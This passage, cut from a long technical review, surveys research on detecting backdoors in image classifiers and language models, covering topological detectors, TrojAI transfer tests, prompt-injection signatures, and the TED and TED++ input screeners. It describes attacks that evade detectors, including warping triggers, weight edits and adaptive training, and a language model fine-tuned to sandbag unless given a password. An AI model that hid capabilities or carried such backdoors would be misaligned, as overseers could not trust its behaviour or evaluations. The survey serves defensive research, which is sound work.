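| Faint reflection | 91.0% | 96.7% | 0.138 | 0.80 | 51% |
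| Invisible pattern specific to each image | 94.4% | 99.9% | 0.155 | 0.94 | 75% |
| Input-aware trigger | 93.9% | 96.6% | 0.164 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Fixed patch | 91.2% | 97.3% | 0.176 | 0.97 | 89% |
| Label-consistent | 91.5% | 99.8% | 0.195 | 0.99 | 98% |

The auditor would miss about four in five of the warping backdoors and three in four of the blended ones. Retraining would hardly help with warping, because the values overlap so much with those of clean networks. The difference between the two averages is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.09). The invisible pattern produces a strong signal, but a threshold set for patches would still miss a quarter of the networks. A detector with all 12 features might do better on any of these attacks.

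The label-consistent result supports Zheng and colleagues' finding. Its signal was the strongest of the eight, and a difference in accuracy can't explain it, because these backdoored networks were as accurate on clean images as the clean networks were.

The evidence on input-dependent triggers is weaker than it looks. Both attacks, the invisible pattern and the input-aware trigger, are among the three that probably used different training settings from the clean networks, and those settings may have affected the loops.

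*Model X-ray* (2024), which detects backdoors from the boundaries between a network's classes, offers a possible explanation for the weak signal from blended triggers. These triggers evaded one of its two measures, and it conjectures that blending a pattern into the image may not create a shortcut. But the blended attack in *Be Persistent* had the lowest success rate, so its backdoors may just have been weaker.

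A threshold may not carry over between architectures either. *Be Persistent* did not test backdoored DenseNets, but in its experiment on unlearnable images, a threshold halfway between the averages for clean ResNets and for ResNets trained on one kind of unlearnable image would flag about 73% of clean DenseNets.

### Gaps in the comparisons

Later studies have often left the topological detector out of their comparisons. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compares its method with nine earlier detectors, none of them topological. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) covers backdoored vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, but does not include the topological detector among its five baselines.

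The detector's requirements may have caused some confusion. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that need the whole training dataset. The detector needs only a few clean images for each model, although the comparison of 140 networks did need the whole dataset. The list also leaves the detector out of the methods that need reference models, although it does need them.

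There seem to be no published results for the topological detector on filter triggers, networks with several triggers, vision transformers or networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* notes that Ballester and colleagues sampled neurons because computing diagrams of all of them was infeasible for their larger networks. Nobody has shown that the backdoor detector works on a sample.

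Backdoor defences are often tested narrowly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on them. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet. ResNets were the most common networks, and most triggers were visible patches. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks.

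The experiments by Zheng and colleagues fit this description closely, with three data sources, three network families and three kinds of trigger. They also used a high poisoning rate of 20%. Abad and colleagues found that rates of 1% and 5% were the most common and that only about 10% of papers used 20%.

Abad and colleagues also tested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, but did not include the topological detector. One defence, Trap and Replace, cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% for a DenseNet but only to about 51% for a vision transformer. On ImageNet, just one of the defences with reported results stopped the attacks while keeping the network useful. Most of the 16 remove backdoors or filter training data, so these results do not predict how a model-level detector would perform, but they show that a defence's success on small images and familiar architectures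 does not reliably carry over to other settings.

### Testing a trained detector on unfamiliar models

Other detectors have been given the transfer tests that are missing here. *TOP* (2021) trained a detector on one type of trigger and tested it on others. It also trained the detector on one TrojAI round and tested it on another. The detector relies on a single score for how readily a change that fools the network on one image also works on other images. With only one clean and one backdoored reference model, its AUC was above 0.8 in every round.

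The topological detector trains a neural network on 12 features from about 100 reference models. This gives it more opportunity to pick up peculiarities of those models than a detector that uses a single score and has little to learn except where to put the threshold.

*ArcGen* (2025) tests a detector on both new attacks and new architectures. The researchers left three stealthy attacks, including image warping, out of the detector's training and then tested it on them, using both architectures seen in training and unfamiliar ones. On every unfamiliar architecture, it clearly outperformed ULP and MNTD, another detector that learns from reference models. A similar experiment could train the topological detector on ResNets with fixed patches and test it on DenseNets with warping or blended triggers.

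In a TrojAI transfer test, Reese and colleagues took the detectors that teams had submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4, all of which involved image classification, and ran each round's detectors on models from the other two. One leading team's Round 2 detectors did well on Round 2, carried over slightly to Round 3 and did poorly on Round 4. Another team's Round 3 detectors did well only on Round 3. By Round 4, the first team had detectors that transferred better, working well on Rounds 2 and 4 and moderately well on Round 3.

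These results are in cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so they may understate how well the detectors ranked unfamiliar models. Suppose a detector gives every clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor and every backdoored model 99%. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but with equal numbers of both, its cross-entropy is about 1.16, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. An auditor with a few reference models from the new setting could correct such an error by moving the threshold, but this would not fix a bad ranking.

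Reese and colleagues also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns the details of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. They compared results on each team's training models with those on two sets of models that TrojAI had withheld from the teams. Three early submissions by the leading team in Round 4 did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and met the programme's target for the round.

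One group, whose name ended in "SBU", never came close to that target. The suffix probably stands for Stony Brook University, where Zheng and Chen worked. Reese and colleagues do not identify the group's method, so its failure is weak evidence about the topological detector. Their description of the topological detector includes no new test results.

Across the programme, many detectors worked well despite changes in architecture and training dataset. They were much more sensitive to the trigger's characteristics, the model's accuracy, and training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An auditor who receives a model from a vendor may not know those settings, which would make it hard to build matching reference models.

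Detection methods were even harder to carry over to another kind of data. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language and took teams substantial work to adapt. They state that the topological detector can be applied to other types of network but offer no experiment to support this, so it needs to be tested separately on language models.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

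Most detection experiments use backdoors that almost always work. Zheng and colleagues set minimum success rates for their attacks, the lowest being 75% for the label-consistent attack. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may accept a much lower rate.

Reese and colleagues tested other detectors on such backdoors, using language models that TrojAI had rejected because their triggers were too unreliable. The results were mixed:

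- In a question-answering round, models had needed a score of at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, where the score measures how closely the answers match the attacker's. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors still found them almost as easily, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.
- In a later round with larger language models, the researchers took the four best detectors, all of which had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test. On 12 models whose triggers all had success rates below 95%, some detectors did much worse, and the worst was close to guessing.

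The second test is small, but it shows that a perfect score on reliable backdoors guarantees little about less reliable ones.

A backdoor that works less often may or may not be harder for a topological detector to find. If it works less often because neurons respond more weakly to the trigger, their correlations should fall. In the earlier example of two neurons that respond to a mark on a fifth of the images, halving the response from two standard deviations to one reduces the correlation from 0.39 to 0.14. But the signature could survive if the trigger still produces a strong response that fails to change the final prediction on some images. The success rate alone is not a reliable guide to the strength of the signal. In *Be Persistent*, warping succeeded 98.6% of the time but left the weakest signal of the eight attacks.

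### Backdoors made by editing weights

All the networks in the topological experiments described so far were backdoored through training, but an attacker with access to a finished model can add a backdoor without training it. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a method called Lazarus that edits fewer than 10 neurons in the language model behind an AI agent. They chose dormant neurons, which rarely activate, and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

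This is a difficult case for a topological detector that has only clean inputs. Suppose an attacker edits an image classifier in the same way, and the edited neurons are silent on the auditor's images both before and after the edit. Every other neuron then has the same activations as in the original model, so the distances between neurons don't change, and neither does the persistence diagram. The detector therefore gives both versions the same score, and its AUC on a test set of such pairs would be exactly 0.5.

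Training on poisoned data, by contrast, can change weights throughout the network. If the topological detector relies on those widespread changes, its results on poisoned networks give little reason to expect it to work on edited ones.

Some edits might still leave a trace, because altered images could partly activate the edited neurons. Inputs that contain the trigger would activate them fully, but the auditor does not have such inputs. No one seems to have published topological tests on models edited this way. A good test would compare each edited model with its original, computing both models' diagrams once from altered clean inputs and once from inputs with the trigger. If the diagrams differed only when the trigger was present, the edit would have left a signature that an auditor could not observe.

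## Topological signatures of backdoors in language models

Zheng and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection unsolved for large language models. The main topological study of the problem is *Holes in Latent Space* by Fay, Wang and colleagues (2025), who presented a revised version in 2026 as *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*. Like Zheng and colleagues, they use persistent homology, but each point represents a prompt instead of a neuron.

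Activations can be arranged in a table with one row per prompt and one column per neuron. Fay and colleagues compare the rows of such a table, whereas Zheng and colleagues compare its columns. For Fay and colleagues, each row holds one layer's activations at the prompt's last token (a token is a word or part of a word), when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to generate its answer. The distance between two prompts is the straight-line distance between their rows. The persistence diagram therefore describes a cloud of points, one per prompt, in a single layer.

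### From prompts to 41 numbers

The method compares two groups of prompts given to the same model, for example prompts with and without a trigger:

1. Run the prompts and record the last-token activations in one layer. In the two models used for the backdoor experiment, each prompt gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Draw 64 random subsamples of 4,096 prompts from each group.
3. Compute the barcode of each subsample.
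4. Reduce each barcode to 41 summary statistics.
5. Where two statistics have a correlation above 0.5, keep only one of them.
6. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the subsamples to predict which group each came from, and test it on the rest.

Of the 41 statistics, 35 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of components, and the births, deaths, persistence and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total persistence and their persistent entropy, computed separately for components and loops.

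Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total persistence is spread over the bars. If bar $i$ has persistence $\ell_i$, then

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

Four loops of equal persistence have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If one loop accounts for 97% of the total persistence and the others for 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17.

A cloud of 4,096 points can contain 11.4 billion triangles, about 20 times as many as the largest complexes in the image experiments. A version of Ripser that runs on graphics processors computed each barcode in only 37 seconds, and all 128 barcodes for a layer took about 10 minutes on four processors.

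### Compression under prompt injection

Fay and colleagues' main experiment is about prompt injection, not backdoors. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user. The dataset has more than 62,000 prompts, some clean and some with an injected instruction. They analysed six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and the classifier separated clean from injected subsamples perfectly in all six.

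The injected prompts generally formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, for example, injected subsamples had about 166 fewer loops than clean ones, and their loops appeared 14.7 units later on average. The injected prompts' components also died later. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression" because a few large features replace many small ones. The name is a little misleading, since later component deaths mean the prompts lie farther apart.

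One exception was the last layer of the smallest model, Phi3-mini, where injected subsamples had about 136 more loops than clean ones. Another was the largest model, LLaMA3 70B, where injected subsamples had more loops than clean ones in some layers and fewer in others.

The later deaths of components might seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found earlier deaths in backdoored networks. But the two results measure different things, as a small example with two neurons and four prompts shows:

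| Activations of the four prompts | Distance between the two neurons | Average death of components in the prompt cloud |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6) | 0 | 2.83 |

In the second row, the neurons are perfectly correlated, so they merge earlier than in the first row, but the prompts are farther apart, so they merge later. So the same change in a network can move the two statistics in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues also compared different networks, whereas Fay and colleagues compared different inputs to one network. For these reasons, neither result confirms or contradicts the other.

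Fay and colleagues also tried injections from a public contest, including some that contestants had designed to evade an activation-based detector. In layer 16 of Mistral, the attack cloud had 4 loops and the clean cloud had 12. The attack cloud also had fewer components in its barcode, 50 against 64. The number of components depends on the number of distinct points, so the attack cloud probably had fewer points, and a cloud with fewer points tends to have fewer loops even without an attack.

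### One neuron in two layers

In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues return to neurons and produce a separate diagram for each prompt. A neuron here is one position in a layer's list of activations. They plot each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer as the horizontal coordinate and the activation at the same position in another layer as the vertical coordinate. The more the activation changes between the two layers, the farther the point lies from the diagonal. They then compute the persistent homology of these points.

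The comparison covered 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected prompts. In Mistral, clean prompts had greater total loop persistence in the early layers, but injected prompts overtook them at around layer 12. LLaMA3 8B showed a similar crossover at around layer 15 or later. In Phi3-mini, clean prompts had higher values throughout.

As a control, Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons' positions, which keeps all the activation values but breaks the pairing between layers. In Mistral, shuffling removed the difference between clean and injected prompts, so the difference depends on how individual neurons change between layers and not just on the range of values in each layer.

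The difference was clear for layers one or three apart but had largely faded for layers ten apart. This does not support the idea of long cross-layer shortcuts, but it is not strong evidence against them. The method pairs each neuron only with the neuron at the same position in another layer, so it would miss an early neuron that drives a late neuron at a different position. Fay and colleagues also report this analysis only for prompt injection.

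They suggest that an analyst without labels could find the most informative layers by looking for those where a statistic varies most across all prompts. For total loop persistence in Mistral, the rank correlation between this variance and the gap between the two groups was 0.78. Part of that correlation is automatic, because when the groups are equally large and their averages differ by $\Delta$, the gap adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the overall variance. The approach also requires a sample that contains many attacks.

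### A model that needs a password

For the backdoor experiment, Fay and colleagues trained models to sandbag, or perform worse than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The password is the trigger, but unlike a usual backdoor trigger, it makes the model behave well instead of misbehave. Fay and colleagues call the model "locked" without the password and "elicited" with it.

They used GPT-4 to write 3,347 questions similar to those in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed questions that the original models couldn't answer, so a wrong answer after training would reflect hidden knowledge and not ignorance. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training question appeared twice, once with the password and the right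 answer, and once with a wrong answer and no password. They then recorded last-token activations on held-out questions with and without the password.

Logistic regression again separated the two groups perfectly, but their differences did not always match the pattern from prompt injection. Fay and colleagues treat the locked state as the adversarial one, so compression should give it fewer loops, which appear later and last longer, and lower entropy. The table shows the locked average minus the elicited average for each statistic.

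| Model and layer | Birth of loops | Persistence of loops | Number of loops | Entropy of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected under compression* | *+* | *+* | *−* | *−* |
| LLaMA3 8B, layer 1 | +0.013 | +0.0005 | −3.2 | −0.016 |
| LLaMA3 8B, layer 8 | +0.343 | +0.0130 | −27.9 | −0.065 |
| LLaMA3 8B, layer 16 | +0.048 | −0.0021 | −135.3 | −0.211 |
| LLaMA3 8B, layer 24 | +0.117 | +0.0037 | −61.9 | −0.010 |
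| LLaMA3 8B, layer 32 | +0.975 | +0.0707 | −28.3 | −0.062 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 1 | +0.005 | +0.0002 | −27.2 | −0.094 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 8 | +0.193 | +0.0064 | −14.1 | −0.031 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 16 | −0.039 | +0.0041 | −10.9 | −0.028 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 24 | −0.672 | −0.0315 | +0.2 | +0.036 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 32 | −14.645 | −0.6503 | −9.3 | +0.001 |

LLaMA shows compression except in the persistence of loops in layer 16. Mistral fits the pattern in layers 1 and 8, but from layer 16 onward its locked loops are born earlier than its elicited ones, and in the last two layers they are also shorter-lived. The reversal in the last layer is nearly as large as the effect of prompt injection there (14.6 units against 14.7). Fay and colleagues describe the signature as consistent across both kinds of attack, but the Mistral results do not support that.

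The reversal may reflect the size of the cloud more than its shape. If every activation grew by the same factor, the births, deaths and persistence of loops would all grow by that factor, while the number of loops and their entropy would stay the same. Mistral's last layer comes close to this, since the entropy hardly differs between the two states. Layer 16 of LLaMA is better evidence of a change in shape, because the locked state has 135 fewer loops but their births change little.

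Another possible explanation has little to do with hiding. In the last layer, the activations at the last token largely determine the next word. If the locked version of Mistral gave a narrower range of answers than the elicited version, its activations would lie closer together. Comparing prompts that led to the same answer in both versions would test this.

The components provide evidence against compression in both models. Under prompt injection, the classifier associated a low average death of components with clean subsamples. In the backdoor experiment, it associated a low value with the locked state in four of the five Mistral layers and three of the five LLaMA layers. This evidence is weaker than a difference between group averages, because the direction of a statistic's effect in a classifier can depend on which other statistics are included.

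The reversed arrangement also makes it hard to say what compression would mean for an ordinary backdoor. With prompt injection, compression appeared in the prompts that contained the attacker's text, but in LLaMA it appeared in the prompts without the password. It therefore can't be a general sign that a trigger is present. It might accompany bad behaviour instead, but two models with one kind of backdoor are too few to establish that, especially when they disagree.

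### What perfect separation means

The classifier's perfect scores are for whole subsamples, not single prompts, and very small differences between prompts can produce these scores. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed and averages 0.2 standard deviations higher for locked prompts. Using it to classify single prompts gives an AUC of only 0.56. But the average over 4,096 independent prompts has a standard deviation 1/64 as large, so the same difference is about 13 of these smaller standard deviations. A classifier given those averages would make almost no mistakes.

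The subsamples are also not independent. For prompt injection, each group's 64 subsamples contain 262,144 points in total, but the dataset has only about 62,000 prompts, so the same prompts recur in the training and test subsamples. The problem is worse for the backdoor. That dataset has 3,347 questions, and Fay and colleagues used only a held-out portion of them, so each subsample of 4,096 must include some questions more than once. They do not explain how they drew these subsamples. If they drew with replacement from 700 held-out questions, for example, each subsample would contain nearly all 700, and the 64 subsamples would be nearly identical.

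Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) were more careful about this in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They used the same 41 statistics but averaged the overlapping subsamples before testing for differences, because they are not independent observations. They also retrained three of their models with different random seeds.

The password text itself could also cause the separation. It appears in every elicited prompt and no locked prompt, so the activations could differ even in a model that had never learned to sandbag. Fay and colleagues do not report two controls that would help test this. The first is to run the original models on the same prompts, with and without the password, which would show how much of the difference comes from the extra text. The second is to fine-tune a model to answer correctly both with and without the password.

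Even if the separation is entirely due to the backdoor, the method cannot be used to scan an unknown model, because it needs a group of prompts from each state and an auditor without the password can produce only the locked group. The auditor could compare that group with the same prompts in the original model, if it is available, but a difference would not be specific to backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the topology. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both, and the direction of the change depended on the starting model. The entropy of components fell in the three that started as plain pretrained models, usually most for harmlessness training, and rose in the fourth, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

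The method also isn't an input-level detector, because a single prompt is one point and has no shape. Adding a prompt to a large reference cloud barely changes the averages. If 4,096 components die at an average of 50 and a new prompt adds one that dies at 100, the average rises by only about 0.01. Smaller groups can work. Fay and colleagues separated clean from injected prompts in the later layers of Mistral with subsamples of only 100, but every prompt in a subsample was of the same kind. In real use, a few triggered prompts would probably be mixed with many normal ones, which would weaken the signal.

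Simpler methods are competitive with topological ones. In the prompt-injection experiment, linear classifiers did almost as well even though they classified single activations, which is harder than classifying groups of thousands. Fay and colleagues report no such comparison for the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2024. They used pairs of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the last-token activations, then used that direction to score new prompts. The score identified prompts that would set off the bad behaviour, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor examples of that behaviour.

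Topology could still capture information that simpler measures miss. Malhotra and colleagues compared it with the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. These three measures changed early in fine-tuning and then quickly settled, while the loops kept changing. Repeating the comparison on backdoored models, with a linear classifier added, would show whether the loops are useful for detection.

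### Attention maps

A third choice is to use the tokens in a text as points and set the distances between them from the language model's attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens in the text, which sum to 1 and determine how much information the token receives from each. Treating strong weights as short distances gives a graph for every head and every input. Researchers have applied persistent homology to such graphs for other purposes, such as finding security flaws in source code. No published studies seem to use it to find backdoors in language models, and the existing work on backdoors relies on simpler attention statistics.

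*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to misjudge a text's sentiment when a trigger word appeared. In some attention heads, several other tokens attended strongly to the trigger. The paper's detector is based on this behaviour, called "attention focus drifting". *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes the detector.

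Newer models show similar effects. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) found attention heads that focused on the trigger in backdoored versions of Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) instead measured the cosine similarity between heads in three backdoored models. The 99th percentile was between 0.89 and 0.93 for clean inputs and between 0.97 and 0.995 for inputs with the trigger.

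Persistent homology could detect the concentration of attention on a trigger, probably without using loops. Suppose every token gives the trigger an attention weight of 0.8, and the distance between two tokens is one minus the larger of the weights they give each other. Every token is then within 0.2 of the trigger, so all the components merge by that threshold. Any two other tokens are at least 0.8 apart, and when an edge between them appears, it immediately completes a filled triangle with the trigger, so no lasting loop can form. The average death of components would reveal the pattern, but so would adding up the attention each token receives.

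The similarity between heads would suit a correlation graph better, with heads as points instead of neurons. On inputs with the trigger, the most similar heads would merge earlier, much as neurons did in the backdoored image classifiers. An auditor would still need an input that at least partly sets off the backdoor. Changing one pixel of an image slightly may do this, but text has no equally small change, because replacing a token changes a whole word or part of one.

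## Detecting triggered inputs by their neighbours in each layer

The method of Fay and colleagues cannot judge inputs one at a time. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TED, which can do this by comparing each input with a small set of clean examples. TED measures how close the input is to examples of its predicted class in every layer, and flags the input if the pattern across layers is unusual.

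TED screens inputs for triggers while a model is in use, whereas the correlation-graph detector is meant to identify backdoored models before release. TED needs no reference models, but the defender must have some clean, labelled examples and access to the activations in every layer.

### Ranks from the first layer to the last

A 9 with the attacker's mark still looks like a 9. Early layers respond mostly to simple features such as shape and texture, so they should place it near other 9s. The output layer has to classify it as a 0, so its representation must move towards the 0s somewhere in between. An ordinary 0 should be close to other 0s from early on.

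TED turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Choose $m$ clean examples from each of the $c$ classes and store their activations in every layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
3. In each layer $l$, sort all $cm$ examples by their distance from the input. Record the position of the first example that belongs to the predicted class. This is the rank $K_l$.
4. Collect the ranks from all $N$ layers into a vector, $(K_1, K_2, \dots, K_N)$.
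5. Compare this vector with those of the clean examples and flag the input if it is an outlier.

Suppose a network has four layers and the defender has two examples each of the digits 0, 4 and 9. The network classifies both a marked 9 and an ordinary 0 as 0, so the rank is the position of the first 0 in each list.

| Layer | Marked 9: examples from nearest to farthest | Rank | Ordinary 0: examples from nearest to farthest | Rank |
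|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 5 | 9, 0, 0, 4, 9, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9, 4, 9, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 0, 0, 9, 4, 9, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9, 0, 9, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 9, 9, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 9, 4, 9, 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 4, 9, 4, 9 | 1 |

Both images have rank 1 in the last layer, so that layer alone could not distinguish them. Their full vectors, (5, 4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), differ in every earlier layer.

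Mo and colleagues find outliers with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the main directions in which the clean vectors vary. One simple score is the squared error after fitting a new vector along those directions. If the clean vectors vary only in the first layer and have rank 1 in all the others, the best fit to the marked 9 is (5, 1, 1, 1). Its squared error is $3^2+1^2=10$, while the ordinary 0 fits exactly. The marked 9's high rank in the first layer adds nothing to its score, because clean images also vary there.

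The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of the clean examples to reject, usually 5%.

### Closeness without homology

Mo and colleagues call the method topological because it depends on which examples are neighbours and not on how far away they are. Layers have different numbers of neurons, so distances in one layer may not be comparable to distances in another. Ranks avoid this problem because multiplying every distance in a layer by ten would leave them unchanged, although it would change the births and deaths in a persistence diagram.

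TED has little else in common with the methods based on persistent homology. It does not build a filtration, identify components or loops, or compute homology.

Ranks are not strictly topological either, because stretching can change them. Suppose one example is 1 unit to the right of the input and another is 2 units above it. The first is nearer, but stretching the picture horizontally by a factor of three makes the second nearer.

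### Results on images

Mo and colleagues designed TED to detect a difficult attack that they also created. The attack combines a one-to-one backdoor with an input-dependent trigger, so each trigger works on only one image from one source class. It succeeded on 98% to 99% of triggered source-class images in the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic sign) datasets.

They compared TED with STRIP and three other input-level detectors. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the prediction, while SCAn and Beatrix look for statistical differences in the activations. The table shows the share of successful triggered images that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of clean images.

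| Dataset | TED | Beatrix | SCAn | STRIP | SentiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 82.5% | 44% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90% | 36.5% | 0% | 6.75% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 5.25% |

Beatrix performed less well than these results suggest. It also flagged many triggered images from other classes, where the trigger had no effect: 47% of those in CIFAR-10 and 63% of those among the traffic signs. TED flagged only 4% and 0.9%.

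The comparison favours TED, because Mo and colleagues designed the attack to break an assumption the other detectors rely on. On older attacks, detectors built for those attacks did about as well. Against Nguyen and Tran's input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10, TED caught 91.6% of triggered images and Beatrix caught 99%, although TED had fewer false alarms. For a fixed patch that worked on only one source class, TED caught 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and raised false alarms on 0.75% of clean ones, while SCAn's false alarm rate was 0.47%. But SCAn needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable, whereas TED can flag the first one.

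TED also worked on larger problems. Its AUC (the chance that a triggered input scores above a clean one) was 0.997 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and 0.930 on images of 83 people's faces. These tests used 200 clean examples per class, ten times the 20 that Mo and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they fitted the detector on ten ImageNet classes and tested it on ten others, the AUC was still 0.982.

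The choice of layers matters more in small networks. In a four-layer network with another one-to-one backdoor, TED had an AUC of 0.742 when it used only the convolutional layers, but 0.985 when it also used the ReLU and fully connected layers. In an 18-layer network, a random quarter of the convolutional layers was often enough for an accuracy above 90%.

### False alarms on clean models

With the usual threshold, TED flags about 5% of ordinary inputs even if the model has no backdoor, so a flagged input is not evidence that the model is backdoored.

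Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on CIFAR-10, flagging only inputs whose scores were more than four standard deviations above the mean. This caught 92.4% of triggered images in a backdoored network and flagged 0.7% of images in a clean one. Even at this rate, a clean network would produce about 700 false alarms per 100,000 images. Someone would have to inspect these or accept that the system rejects some legitimate inputs.

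### Results on text

For text, Mo and colleagues used versions of BERT that identified toxic tweets. The attacker had changed the model's internal representation of a single word so that it acted as a trigger. The researchers tested two versions of this attack, one that used the task's own data and one that used only general text.

| Detector | First attack: caught | First attack: false alarms | Second attack: caught | Second attack: false alarms |
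|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 92.1% | 21.0% | 94.5% | 19.0% |
| DAN | 93.4% | 30.1% | 93.5% | 21.4% |
| STRIP | 95.0% | 66.1% | 95.0% | 48.9% |

TED had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged about one in five clean tweets, far more than in the image experiments.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. If a layer mixed the examples of all the classes at random, the average rank of the nearest example from any given class would be

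$$\frac{cm+1}{m+1}$$

With 20 examples per class, this is about 9.6 for ten classes but only 1.95 for two, so a triggered input's ranks have less room to stand out in a two-class task. For text, Mo and colleagues recorded the ranks of several nearest neighbours instead of one, which provides more information but does not remove the problem.

Models that generate text have no predicted class, so TED would need a substitute, which could be a comparison of prompts with examples of harmful and harmless requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that harmful prompts with a trigger moved towards the harmless ones in deeper layers of backdoored language models, which is broadly consistent with TED's premise. It did not test whether ranks could detect this movement.

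### When attackers shape the pattern

An attacker who knows about TED would try to make triggered inputs resemble clean inputs of the target class throughout the network. Ranks change in jumps, so the usual training methods cannot optimise them directly. Mo and colleagues instead tried three indirect penalties during training, each intended to move triggered MNIST images closer to the target class in some layers. TED still caught all the triggered images, with an AUC of 0.99.

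They also mislabelled some clean training images so that triggered images would have more neighbours with the attacker's label. TED caught every triggered image until the mislabelled share exceeded 20%. At 50% it caught only half of them, but the network's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%, so a user would probably notice the problem.

TED did less well in later tests. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) tested it on backdoors that an attacker adds while compressing a finished model. TED caught between 0.02% and 92.94% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and dataset.

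*TED-LaST* (2025) addresses attacks that distort how inputs are arranged across the layers. The first of its two changes to TED is to fit a separate outlier detector for each predicted class. Suppose that clean images classified as 0 have ranks of 1 or 2 in the middle layers, while those classified as 8 have ranks from 1 to 30. A triggered image classified as 0 with a rank of 12 would look normal among all the clean images, but not among those classified as 0.

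Second, TED-LaST gives some layers more weight than others, which helps when the attacker has hidden the change in most layers. Suppose that a network has 17 layers, that clean scores in each layer vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a triggered image is 3 standard deviations from the clean mean in only two layers. If we add up the squared deviations from all 17 layers, the image's total is about 3 standard deviations above the clean average. If we add up only those from the two affected layers, it is 9 standard deviations above. It is difficult to choose the right layers without knowing the attack.

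### TED++ and the distance that ranks ignore

Le, Zhang and colleagues identified a different weakness. Ranks are comparable across layers because they ignore distance, so they do not show how far an activation is from the nearest example. Suppose the examples of class 0 lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and those of class 9 at 10, 11 and 12. An activation at −30 has the best possible rank for class 0, although it is 30 units from the nearest example and neighbouring clean examples of the same class are only 1 unit apart.

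Their method, which Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *TED++*, adds a limit on distance. In each layer, it estimates a radius $\tau_l$ from the spacing of nearby clean examples. It keeps the normal rank if the nearest example of the predicted class is within this radius, and otherwise assigns the worst possible rank:

$$R_l=\begin{cases}K_l & \text{if } d_l\le\tau_l\\ cm & \text{if } d_l>\tau_l\end{cases}$$

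Here $d_l$ is the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. In the example on the line, the radius is 1, so the activation at −30 gets rank 6 instead of rank 1. The region within the radius forms a "tube" around each class.

Le and colleagues tested both methods against nine attacks, with only five clean examples per class. Two of the attacks, the adaptive patch and the adaptive blend, come from earlier research on making triggered and clean activations hard to separate. The table shows results for these two and two simpler attacks on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues report AUCs and F1 scores, which account for both missed triggered inputs and false alarms. Nearly all their scores for TED and TED++ fit a test with 50 triggered and 50 clean images, so the counts in the table are reconstructed on that assumption.

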